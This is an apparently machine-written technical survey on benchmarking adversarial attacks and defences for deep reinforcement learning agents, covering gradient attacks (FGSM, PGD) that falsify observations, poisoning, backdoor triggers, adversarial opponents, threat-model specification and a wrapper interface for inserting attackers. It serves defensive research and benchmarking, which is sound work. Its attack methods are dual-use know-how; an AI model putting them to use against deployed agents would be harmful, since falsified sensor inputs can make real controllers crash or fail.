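# Benchmarking adversarial attacks and defences in reinforcement learning

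## Agents, attackers and defences: what a robustness benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding it for the results. At each step, the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number as its reward. Over many rounds of practice, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Neural networks are sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in their inputs, so an attacker who can slightly falsify what the agent observes can often make a capable agent fail. Researchers have proposed many such attacks and defences against them. A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, attacks and scoring rules for comparing these attacks and defences.

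LunarLander is a convenient example. In this small game, the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. At every step it receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position and velocity, angle, angular velocity, and two flags that turn to 1 when a leg touches the ground. It has four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. According to the game's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the reward rises as the craft nears the pad, slows down and levels out. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of engine use subtracts 0.3 for the main engine or 0.03 for a side engine. A safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. An episode that scores at least 200 counts as a solution.

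### The task in mathematical form

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In LunarLander, the eight numbers serve as the state and the physics simulation determines $p$.

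A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The sum of the rewards that the agent collects in one episode is its return, which in LunarLander is simply the score. Learning algorithms mostly work with a discounted expectation of that sum, the value function, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, write in the usual way:

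$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The agent can use it to rank the actions available in a state, and an attacker can use the same ranking to steer the agent towards a bad action.

### False observations, true consequences

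An attacker sits between the environment and the agent. When the true state is $s$, the agent receives $s + \delta$, where $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The policy chooses an action based on $s + \delta$, but the environment applies that action to $s$, and the reward also depends on $s$. In LunarLander, an attacker might shift the reported angle by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), causing the policy to fire an engine to correct a tilt that does not exist.

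Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this arrangement into a formal object, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to the ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of permitted false observations and an adversary $\nu$ that picks one of them, $\nu(s) \in B(s)$. In their experiments $B(s)$ contains every $\hat s$ with $\|s - \hat s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no single number may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The value of a policy under attack then satisfies

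$$\tilde V_{\pi \circ \nu}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_{\pi \circ \nu}(s')\big]$$

The false observation $\nu(s)$ occurs in one place only, inside the policy. Everything else depends on the true state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a recursion of this kind, with a minimum over $B(s)$ at each step, converges to the value under the strongest adversary when the policy is fixed and the adversary's choice depends only on the current state. A benchmark would ideally report this worst-case value, but computing it exactly for a neural network over eight continuous numbers is impractical, so benchmarks run particular attacks. The attacked return, the victim's average return with an attacker present, is then only an upper bound on its return against the worst attacker within the budget. A weak attack gives a loose bound and makes the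 victim look safer than it is.

A benchmark has to report the clean return, measured without an attacker, alongside the return under attack. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which the best ordinary policy earns nothing once an adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its observations. Ranking policies by attacked return alone would therefore favour the random one, even though it is useless. Zhang and colleagues also prove that under the strongest adversary there may be no policy that is best in every state, so even in theory a defence may have to give up value in some states to protect others.

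"Robust reinforcement learning" also has an older meaning. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state but the environment varies, as when a gust of wind pushes the lander sideways. An agent that copes with wind may still crash if it receives a false altitude reading. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, warns against confusing the two kinds of robustness.

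### Two gradient attacks

The simplest widely used attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from work on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied it to agents. Take a linear function $w^\top x$ and allow each input to change by at most $\varepsilon$. The change that raises the output most is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$: push every input to its limit in whichever direction helps. FGSM treats the network as if it were linear near the current observation $o$ and uses the gradient of a loss $\mathcal{L}$ in place of $w$:

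$$\tilde o = o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta, o)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In LunarLander, each of the eight numbers moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$ unless its gradient is zero.

In image classification, the loss compares the network's output with the true label. An agent has no true label, so Huang and colleagues assume that the trained policy is good and treat its preferred action as the correct answer. Raising the loss then makes that action less probable. Deep Q-networks (DQN) estimate $Q$ and always take the action with the highest estimate. Attacking them requires an extra step, because tiny changes in the input almost never change the chosen action and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues convert the Q-values into probabilities to compute the attack and leave the agent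 unchanged.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$o^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Proj}_{B(o)}\Big[o^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o^{(k)}} \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta, o^{(k)})\big)\Big], \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The projection clips each number back to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Recomputing the gradient helps because the linear approximation behind FGSM gets worse with distance from $o$. A typical setting is $K = 10$ steps of size $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$, the default in the benchmark library from *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026).

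### Defences added to the policy and defences trained into it

An inference-time defence is a component added to a trained policy. One of the simplest is a moving average, which gives the policy the mean of the last three observations instead of the latest one. This reduces a false reading that lasts one step to a third of its size, but it doesn't reduce one that the attacker holds constant. The filter also has a drawback when nobody is attacking, because the lander steers by readings that are on average one step old.

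A training-time defence changes how the policy is trained, and so yields a different policy. Zhang and colleagues' method adds a penalty to the training objective of an existing algorithm. For proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that here outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ with covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)$$

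For each state met in training, the method finds the permitted false observation that changes the action most and penalises the size of that change. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, ordinary PPO's return fell from 5,271 without an attack to 884 under the strongest of five attacks. A version trained with the penalty scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under attack. On Walker2d, another walking task, the same version fell from 4,912 to 2,468, which is better than the undefended agent's 914 but only about half its clean return.

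Filters and training-time defences need different comparisons. A filter can be tested by running the same policy with and without it, so any difference in clean return is due to the filter. A training-time defence changes the policy. The Humanoid agent's clean return rose by more than 1,300 points, so part of its higher return under attack may come from walking better. In both cases, a benchmark should score the whole defended agent, including the policy and any defence around it.

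### Why image-classifier benchmarks do not carry over

RobustBench has for years been a shared benchmark for image classification, which supplies pretrained models and a standard evaluation. Each test image is a separate trial with a right answer, and the score is the share of images the model still labels correctly under attack. A reinforcement learning agent's performance has no comparable unit that can be marked right or wrong and counted.

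One wrong label has no effect on the next image. One wrong burst of the engine changes the lander's speed and angle, hence every later state, and may carry the policy into situations that it seldom met in training. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If false observations can shift the policy's action probabilities by at most $D$ (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), the loss in value is at most $\alpha D$, with

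$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max |R|$$

This $\alpha$ is not the PGD step size. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, it is almost 20,000 times the largest single reward. No two values can differ by more than 200 times that reward at this discount, so the bound is informative only when $D$ is below about one per cent. Real losses may be far smaller than the bound, but the formula still gives a reason to distrust any score that only counts how often an attack changed the action. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that accuracy is not enough for agents and that attacks and defences have to take time into account.

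Percentage losses in return also can't be compared across tasks unless the benchmark fixes reference points. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 per cent, but LunarLander's return has no natural zero. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant that splits the reward into its parts, lists the part for approaching the pad smoothly as unbounded in both directions. Suppose an attack reduces an agent's return from 250 to 50, a loss of 80 per cent. Adding 100 points to every episode would not change how well the agent flies, but the same attack would then reduce its return from 350 to 150, a loss of 57 per cent. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, falling from the highest score to the lowest is a loss of 200 per cent.

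The attacker's aim also matters. An attack on a classifier usually succeeds if it causes any wrong label. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) observe that agents, unlike classifiers, have a worst action, the one with the lowest $Q$, and that making the best action less likely need not make the worst one more likely. An attack that changes the lander's action from "fire main engine" to "do nothing" may barely reduce its return at high altitude, but causes a crash just above the ground.

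The choice of attack can greatly change the measured robustness. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d whose clean return was about 4,620. An attack designed to change the agent's action as much as possible reduced the return only to 4,469, almost the same as random noise (4,480). An attack designed to make the agent choose the action with the lowest estimated value reduced it to 914. A benchmark that used only the first attack would have made the agent look robust. On Humanoid the two attacks left similar returns, 1,140 and 1,036, so it would have been hard to foresee that the first would do so little on Walker2d.

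Finally, results vary from one training run to the next. Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed dataset, an agent gathers its own data, and Huang and colleagues point out that even the random initial weights affect which states it meets. They trained five policies for each game and algorithm and kept at most three of those that came within 80 per cent of the best score; for some combinations only one qualified. This is a reasonable way to measure how vulnerable successful agents are, but it does not show how a training method usually turns out. Zhang and colleagues repeated training at least 15 times for their main PPO comparison. For another algorithm, they did 11 runs and reported the agent with the median return under attack.

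### From separate attack papers to calls for a common benchmark

Several groups studied these attacks within a few months in 2017. In February, Huang and colleagues attacked agents playing four Atari games and, by their own account, were the first to feed adversarial examples to a trained agent at test time. In many cases, a budget of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the return by at least half. A change this small disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8 bits, so the result is more striking as a fact about networks than as a practical threat. In May, Kos and Song (2017) reported in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that FGSM was orders of magnitude more effective than random noise on Pong. They also used the agent's value function to decide when to attack. Pattanaik and colleagues studied control tasks with few inputs, such as balancing a pole, and measured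 the budget by a different norm.

Each group used its own tasks and measures, so their conclusions about defences were hard to reconcile. Adversarial training, which exposes the agent to attacks while it learns, is one example. Kos and Song reported that a retrained Pong agent resisted FGSM, even at strengths it had not trained on. Pattanaik and colleagues also reported greater robustness, but to changes in physical parameters such as mass and friction. Zhang and colleagues then tested adversarially trained DQN agents on Pong with ten-step PGD and recorded −21, the lowest possible score. These findings do not strictly contradict one another, since the learning algorithms, the attacks and the meaning of "robust" all differ, but a reader cannot tell which difference accounts for the disagreement.

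Even careful comparisons had this problem. Zhang and colleagues compared their own agents under ten-step PGD to another group's published results under a weaker four-step version. They also found what they call a glitch in the attack formula of Pattanaik and colleagues, which evaluated the gradient at the perturbed state instead of the true state. They reported that the corrected attack was more successful.

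Ilahi and colleagues listed the defences known by 2020 with the algorithm and environment each used, and few of the defences share both. They called for a reusable, quantitative way to measure robustness. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still found no unified standard and asked for one that would also account for the computation required and safety constraints. Schott and colleagues note that RobustBench doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and describe the two suites built to do so, RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium, as young and not yet widely adopted. In June 2026, nine years after the first attack papers, Mohan and colleagues still described the field as highly fragmented.

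## Specifying the attacker so that every defence faces the same one

A reader can compare two defences only if both faced the same attacker, and a line such as "tested at ε = 0.05" describes very little of that attacker. A full description, called the threat model, covers what the attacker can alter, by how much, when, and with what knowledge. Papers differ on all of these points, so a benchmark has to fix them in writing before anyone runs a defence.

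### The channel

The channel is the part of the loop between agent and environment that the attacker can alter. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks into three channels: observations, actions and the environment's dynamics. Malicious software can change the pixels a robot receives from its camera. A flaw in a Bluetooth link can let an attacker rewrite commands on their way to a motor. Someone can change the road surface under a self-driving car, or the distribution of mass in a robot. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of control and robotics tasks, adds the reward that the agent observes. A fifth channel is the behaviour of another player in the same environment.

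The same ε means different things in different channels. In LunarLander, an ε of 0.1 on the observations may be a false tilt of 0.1 radians. On the actions, ε has no meaning in the four-action version, where an attacker either replaces an engine command or leaves it alone, so the budget has to be a number of replacements or a probability of replacement. For dynamics, the budget is a range for some physical parameter; one of Gu and colleagues' examples lengthens a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Defences are also specific to channels. A moving average over observations can't help a lander when the attacker changes only its engine commands.

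Ten of the twelve attacks that Xiao and colleagues classify alter observations. Their table lists only one attack, a search for harmful changes to the dynamics, as something an attacker could carry out physically. An observation benchmark therefore usually assumes an intruder in the software or the communications, and it should specify where. A filter can act on a false reading inserted between the sensor and the filter, but it is useless against one inserted between the filter and the policy, because that reading never passes through it.

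In Gu and colleagues' framework, the agent updates its policy using the altered reward, so attacks on the reward matter a great deal during training. A finished policy normally doesn't read its reward, and altering it at test time leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. The score would still change if the benchmark added up the altered rewards, so the benchmark must calculate the return from the environment's own reward.

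### Poisoning, backdoors and hostile opponents

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the rewards, observations or transitions from which the agent learns, so that the trained policy performs poorly or has a particular fault. One such fault is a backdoor, where the policy behaves normally until a trigger pattern appears in its observations, then takes the action that the attacker chose in advance. An adversarial opponent is another agent in the environment that acts to make the victim fail. It uses only moves that the rules allow and does not alter the victim's observations.

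Mohan and colleagues mention poisoning and adversarial policies as related threats, but their benchmark covers only attacks on the observations of trained policies. Most parts of such a test-time benchmark can't be reused for the other threats.

Each poisoning attack produces a different policy, so one trained policy can't serve for every attack and each setting needs its own training runs. The natural budget is the share of the training data that the attacker may corrupt, and a distance between observations can only supplement it. The clean return is also no longer a safe reference. Suppose an honestly trained lander scores 250, while a poisoned one scores 100 without a further attack and 90 with one. Dividing 90 by 100 gives 0.9, which looks robust, although the poisoning has already lowered the score by 150 points. A filter applied only after training can't repair the weights.

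A policy with a backdoor may earn a normal clean return. A gradient attack restricted to small changes in ordinary observations may never find the trigger, which can lie far outside the attack's budget. To test a defence against backdoors, evaluators have to plant a known trigger and measure what happens when it appears.

Testing against an opponent requires a task with at least two players, which rules out LunarLander. Gu and colleagues provide one in which a robot arm obstructs another arm at a door. An opponent creates no false observation for a filter to remove and has no ε to vary, so a score such as the area under the curve of return against ε is undefined. Its budget is instead the set of moves open to it and how much it has trained against this victim. A benchmark can reasonably leave out all three threats, but then its results don't measure robustness to them. If a paper claims "robustness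 to attacks" without stating when the attacker acts, readers can't tell which threats the claim covers.

### Which steps the attacker may use

An attack on every step and an attack on a few steps can have the same ε but very different effects. A moving average over three observations doesn't reduce a constant error of ε, but if the attacker may act only on every third step, each average is wrong by ε/3. Two papers could therefore correctly report different results for the same filter, ranging from no effect to removing two thirds of the attack, because they tested it against different attackers.

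How the attacker chooses which steps to attack matters as much as how many it attacks. Errors do the most damage to a lander just above the ground, so "10 per cent of steps" is incomplete without saying whether the attacker picks them at random, at fixed intervals or by looking for the moments when an error would harm the agent most.

Attackers also differ in how often they may change the perturbation. Xiao and colleagues distinguish attacks that compute a new perturbation for each frame from sequential attacks, which compute one on a few frames and apply it to later frames. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts attackers who choose a new disturbance at every step with attackers who fix one for a whole episode. An attacker who chooses at every step can target the agent's most vulnerable states and may push it into states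 from which it cannot recover. A fixed disturbance usually leaves the task solvable but can miss weaknesses that appear only when an attack is precisely timed. As a compromise, some methods limit how fast the disturbance can change.

### What the attacker knows

Papers usually divide attacks into white-box, where the attacker has the policy's weights, and black-box, where the attacker doesn't. Xiao and colleagues classify attacks in more detail, by whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, knows its weights, and can query it (feed it inputs and read the outputs). Seven of their twelve attacks are black-box, and six of those seven need queries. In the remaining one, the attacker trains a separate agent in the same environment, computes the perturbation against that agent, and relies on it also working on the victim.

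The number of queries an attack needs can determine whether it is feasible. Xiao and colleagues' finite-difference attack estimates the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each input and observing the output, which takes two queries per input. One gradient therefore takes 16 queries on LunarLander, which has eight inputs, and more than 14,000 on a game screen of 84 by 84 pixels. They rate this attack as too slow to run in real time, although its sequential version is fast enough. Feasibility also depends on what each query returns. Their imitation attack trains a copy of the victim from the victim's Q-values for all actions, which an attacker who sees only the lander's chosen actions would not have.

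"White-box" is also ambiguous. Some attacks use the critic, a second network that estimates the value of actions or states during training and isn't part of the finished agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that the strength of such an attack depends on the quality of the critic. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so for PPO they had to run the critic attack with a substitute that doesn't quite fit the problem. This attack reduced the Walker2d agent's return by only about 30 points. Another attack, which learns its own action values from data collected while the agent runs, lowered the same agent's return by more than half. Both attackers had the policy's weights, so a report that described them only as white-box would not distinguish them.

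The specification should separately state what the attacker knows about the defence. An oblivious attack is computed against the policy alone, while an adaptive attack is computed against the policy and its defence together. A filter may do well against an oblivious attack but badly against an adaptive one.

### The norm

Unlike the ℓ∞ norm, which depends only on the largest change to any one number, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under ℓ∞ with budget ε, the attacker can move all $d$ numbers by ε at once, which leads to a corner of the permitted cube. The ℓ2 length of that corner is

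$$\|(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, \dots, \varepsilon)\|_2 = \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change an observation of n numbers by an ℓ2 distance of up to √n·ε, which is 2.83ε for LunarLander's 8 numbers and 5ε for 25. At ε = 0.05, these distances are 0.14 and 0.25, while an ℓ2 attacker must stay within 0.05 in both cases. An ℓ2 attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each number by only 0.018 when there are 8 and 0.01 when there are 25.

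The corner gives the greatest possible gap between the two attackers, but how much of that gap matters depends on the policy. If the output is roughly linear in the observation, with weights $w$, the ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ (ε times the sum of the absolute weights) and the ℓ2 attacker by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The ratio of these shifts is 1 if the policy uses a single feature and $\sqrt{d}$ if it uses all of them equally, so no fixed factor converts one budget into the other for every agent.

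Every ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is also a permitted ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, and every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε is a permitted ℓ2 perturbation of size $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An agent's worst-case return under ℓ2 is therefore at least as high as under ℓ∞ at the same ε, and a good ℓ2 result does not guarantee a good ℓ∞ result. Mohan and colleagues use ℓ∞ for agents with discrete actions and ℓ2 for agents with continuous ones, in LunarLander (8 observations) and in a highway driving task (25). Their DQN agents and their agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, thus face different attackers at the same ε.

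Random disturbances need the same care, because some have no maximum size. Gu and colleagues offer both bounded uniform noise and unbounded Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on eight independent features, at least one feature moves by more than 0.05 at about 95 per cent of steps, so this noise is not equivalent to a weak attacker with ε = 0.05.

### The units

Many agents normalise their observations by subtracting each feature's running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation $\sigma_i$ before passing the result to the network. If ε applies after this step, the attacker's change to feature $i$ in the environment's units is $\varepsilon\sigma_i$. With ε = 0.1, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves by 0.05 and one with a standard deviation of 2.0 moves by 0.2.

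That may be sensible for a single agent, because it scales the attack to each feature's usual spread. It becomes unfair when each agent has its own normaliser, because a training-time defence changes how the agent behaves and hence which states it visits. Suppose the lander's angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 radians without a defence and 0.2 with one, because the defended lander flies more steadily. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can misreport the first lander's tilt by 0.05 radians and the second's by only 0.02. The defended agent may look more robust only because its attacker is weaker. The remedy is to compute one set of scales from one reference agent, freeze it and use it to attack all the others.

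Zhang and colleagues did this in their experiments with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another algorithm for continuous actions: the scales are the standard deviations of data from the undefended agent, collected without an attacker. For their PPO experiments they describe the budget just as applying to normalised states, which leaves open whose normalisation it is. Published practice varies a good deal even across a handful of experiments:

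| Experiments | Norm | ε | Where ε applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, DDPG, five simulated control tasks | ℓ∞ | 0.05 to 1.5 | States scaled by the undefended agent's standard deviations |
| Same work, PPO, three simulated control tasks | ℓ∞ | 0.05 to 0.075 | Normalised states |
| Same work, DQN, Atari games | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | Pixels scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Mohan and colleagues, LunarLander and highway driving | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | 0 to 0.05 | No units given |
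| Schott and colleagues, SAC, HalfCheetah | ℓ2 | 0 to 0.2 in testing | The policy's input vector |

Walker2d and HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, both have 17 observations, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on Walker2d allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.21. That is almost the same as the largest ℓ2 test budget on HalfCheetah, 0.2, although the two budgets differ by a factor of four. This comparison assumes that both works measure perturbations on the same scale, which they don't.

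Papers sometimes mislabel attack settings. For the Hopper task, Zhang and colleagues report identical returns under the same attack in their main results and an appendix (779.4 for the undefended agent), but they give ε as 0.075 in the main results, which is 50% larger than the 0.05 in the appendix. Anyone who wants to reproduce the figure has to check the code to find out which value was used.

Perhaps the attacker should not be allowed to change some features. LunarLander's two leg flags are always 0 or 1, so no working sensor would report 0.05. A defence could round that value to 0 without losing information, and would score higher for removing a perturbation that a careful attacker would never send. The specification should therefore list the features the attacker may change and the range in which each must stay.

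### How large the budget should be

Schott and colleagues' survey formulates an attack as a search for either the smallest perturbation that changes the model's output or the most harmful perturbation within a fixed budget ε. The first search yields a distance and the second a return, so their results don't belong in one table. A benchmark for agents needs returns, so its designers have to choose ε.

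One way to choose the attacker's budget is to match the error that the sensors could plausibly have. Zhang and colleagues give bounded measurement error as an example of a permitted set, and their budget of 1/255 for Atari games is one brightness level of an 8-bit image. But their budget of 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm, lets every reading be wrong by one and a half standard deviations. If a feature were normally distributed, an attacker could make its median value look like one in the top 7 per cent. This no longer resembles sensor error, though it may still be a useful stress test.

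The budget also has an upper limit beyond which the test stops measuring defences. If two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy $\|s_1 - s_2\| \le 2\varepsilon$, their midpoint is within ε of both, so the attacker can report the midpoint in either state. If the lander needs full thrust in one and none in the other, a policy that sees only the current observation can't act correctly in both, however well it was trained. An agent with memory might still tell the states apart from earlier observations, so the condition doesn't prove that the task is impossible, but each observation can carry less information about the state as ε grows.

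In January 2026, Schott and colleagues proposed limiting attacks according to what the agent can still achieve under them. In their example, an agent in open country can recover even if an attacker destroys nearly all the information in its observation, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing practically impossible, even with unlimited training. A robust agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but otherwise it learns nothing from the attack.

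Write Ω for the environment, $\Omega^{\xi}$ for the environment under attack ξ, and $\xi^*$ for the strongest attack within the budget. $Q^{*,\Omega^{\xi}}(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent afterwards follows the best policy for that attacked environment. An attack is α-reward-preserving for this state and action if

$$Q^{*,\Omega^{\xi}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^{*,\Omega^{\xi^*}}(s,a) + \alpha\Big(Q^{*,\Omega}(s,a) - Q^{*,\Omega^{\xi^*}}(s,a)\Big)$$

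Suppose the best achievable value is 250 without an attack and −150 under the strongest one. With α = 0.6, an attack qualifies only if some policy can still earn at least −150 + 0.6 × 400 = 90 under it. The victim may earn far less, because the condition applies to the best policy adapted to the attack. At α = 0, every attack within the budget qualifies.

When an agent trains against the worst attack that meets this condition, α also controls how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent prefers a safer action when the gain in worst-case value is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary conditions. This factor is 1.5 at α = 0.6 and 0.43 at α = 0.3. In a small grid world with attacks on the dynamics and a generous budget, standard robust planning was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

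For neural networks, the best policy under each attack is infeasible to compute. Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the agent, and train a network to predict the return for each attack magnitude. A gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation. The method then tries 40 magnitudes, finds the largest one predicted to meet the condition, and draws the actual magnitude from a distribution that exceeds this limit 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee in the definition therefore becomes an estimate based on the return the copy can achieve.

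The experiment took a SAC agent trained normally on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps and trained it for 30 million more under attack. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 were robust across the range of test magnitudes, and α = 0.6 was best. Agents trained at one constant magnitude were robust mainly at that magnitude. Sampling the magnitude uniformly gave broader robustness, but these agents performed worse than the α = 0.6 agent both with and without an attack. In the additional experiments, a baseline suited to one magnitude sometimes did slightly better at that magnitude. The ranking is still tentative because the evidence covers only one task, three training seeds and observation attacks, and α = 0.6 was also chosen using that task.

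The method would be a poor scoring attacker because it adjusts its strength to the agent. Two defences would then face different attackers, which the threat model is meant to prevent. Schott and colleagues compare their finished agents at fixed magnitudes. The definition is more useful to a benchmark as a check on the budget. This check involves training one agent specifically against the attack at a given ε and measuring its return. A good return proves that the task is solvable against that attack, but a poor one is less conclusive because the training may have failed.

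A second check, which takes almost no extra work, is to compare the defended agents with a policy that ignores its observations, such as one that acts at random. If the attacker can alter only observations, this policy has the same expected return at every budget ε. If no defended agent beats it at some ε, ranking the defences at that ε has little practical meaning. A budget too small to hurt the undefended agent leaves the defences no damage to prevent. The useful range lies between these extremes, and testing several budgets within it is more informative than testing one.

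### A specification to fill in

The example column describes a possible LunarLander benchmark. The same sheet has to apply to every defence. If one defence needs a different entry, for example because a task with continuous actions needs a different loss, that defence's results belong in a separate table.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | What the attacker alters, and at which point in the loop | Observations, after the environment and before any defence |
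| Phase | Training, testing or both | Testing only; no poisoning, backdoors or opponents |
| Timing | Share of steps, rule for choosing them, how often the perturbation may change | Every step, with a new perturbation each time |
| Knowledge | Architecture, weights, critic, queries and what they return, defence | Policy weights and the full defence; no critic from training |
| Objective | What the attacker tries to achieve | Lowest expected return over the episode |
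| Features and range | Which inputs are open to attack, and their valid limits | The six continuous features, clipped to the environment's limits; leg flags excluded |
| Norm | The norm and the number of features it covers | ℓ∞ over six features |
| Units | Where ε applies, whose scales, whether frozen | Standard deviations from 100 clean episodes of one undefended agent, frozen |
| Budgets | All values of ε and the reason for the range | 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with each converted to environment units per feature |
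| Computation | Gradient steps, restarts, queries or training steps per attack | 50 gradient steps and 5 restarts per observation |
| Solvability | Return of a specially trained agent and of a policy that ignores observations, at each ε | Both returns, in the same table as the defences |

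## Designing the software interface so that attacks and defences can be swapped

A benchmark of four agents, five attacks and six defences has 120 combinations. Writing a separate program for each would be slow, and accidental differences between the programs would affect the results. The usual solution is an interface, a fixed set of function calls through which any agent, attack and defence can work together. These calls also determine what an attacker can know and alter, sometimes without the designers noticing.

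### How a wrapper inserts an attacker

Much reinforcement learning software in Python uses Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives all its environments the same calls. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Gymnasium*, describe the lack of such a standard as an obstacle to comparing algorithms and building on them. The environment class in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.core* has two main methods:

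- `reset(seed)` starts an episode and returns the first observation and a dictionary of extra information, `info`.
- `step(action)` advances the environment by one step and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags and `info`. The flag `terminated` marks an end that belongs to the task, such as a crash, and `truncated` marks an episode that a time limit cut short.

A wrapper is code placed around an environment that alters what passes in or out of it. It has the same two methods as the environment, so the agent's code doesn't have to change. Wrappers can also surround other wrappers: the Farama Foundation's documentation shows the Hopper task inside four of them. An attack on observations fits into a wrapper of a few lines:

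```
class AttackedEnv:
    def reset(seed):
        s, info = env.reset(seed)
        return attack(s), info

    def step(action):
        s, r, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
        return attack(s), r, terminated, truncated, info
```

Suppose the lander's true tilt is 0.02 radians. `env.step` returns that value as part of `s`, the attack adds 0.05, and the agent receives 0.07. The agent fires a side engine to correct the tilt. On the next call, the wrapper passes this action to `env.step` unchanged, and the simulation applies it to a craft that tilts by only 0.02. The reward also comes directly from the simulation. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) places its attack at the same point in the loop, where it changes the agent's perception but not the underlying state.

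The order of the wrappers determines what ε means. Envelope, a library of environment wrappers, documents a stack in which the wrapper that normalises observations sits near the environment, with the wrappers for time limits and episode statistics outside it. An attack wrapper changes scaled values if it sits outside the normaliser, and values in the environment's own units if it sits inside. An attack inside the normaliser also alters the running means and deviations unless they are frozen, which changes how later observations are scaled.

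Agents that play Atari games often receive the last few frames together, which raises a similar problem. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations* points out that attacking the whole stack requires access to the agent's memory and may exceed the ε bound, because some implementations attack past frames repeatedly. If each attack starts from already altered frames, a frame in a stack of four can be attacked four times and move by up to 4ε. Placing the attack before the stacking step avoids this, because each frame is then attacked only once.

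### RoAd-RL's four parts

RoAd-RL, the library of Mohan and colleagues, separates the attack from the environment and gives each part of the benchmark its own class. The following signatures show what each part receives and returns:

| Part | Signature | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | `act(obs) -> action` | Chooses an action |
| Differentiable policy | `forward(obs)`, `loss(obs)` | Gives gradient attacks the network's output and a loss |
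| Attack | `apply(obs, policy, ctx) -> obs` | Falsifies an observation |
| Defence | `apply(obs, ctx) -> obs` | Transforms the observation before the policy receives it |
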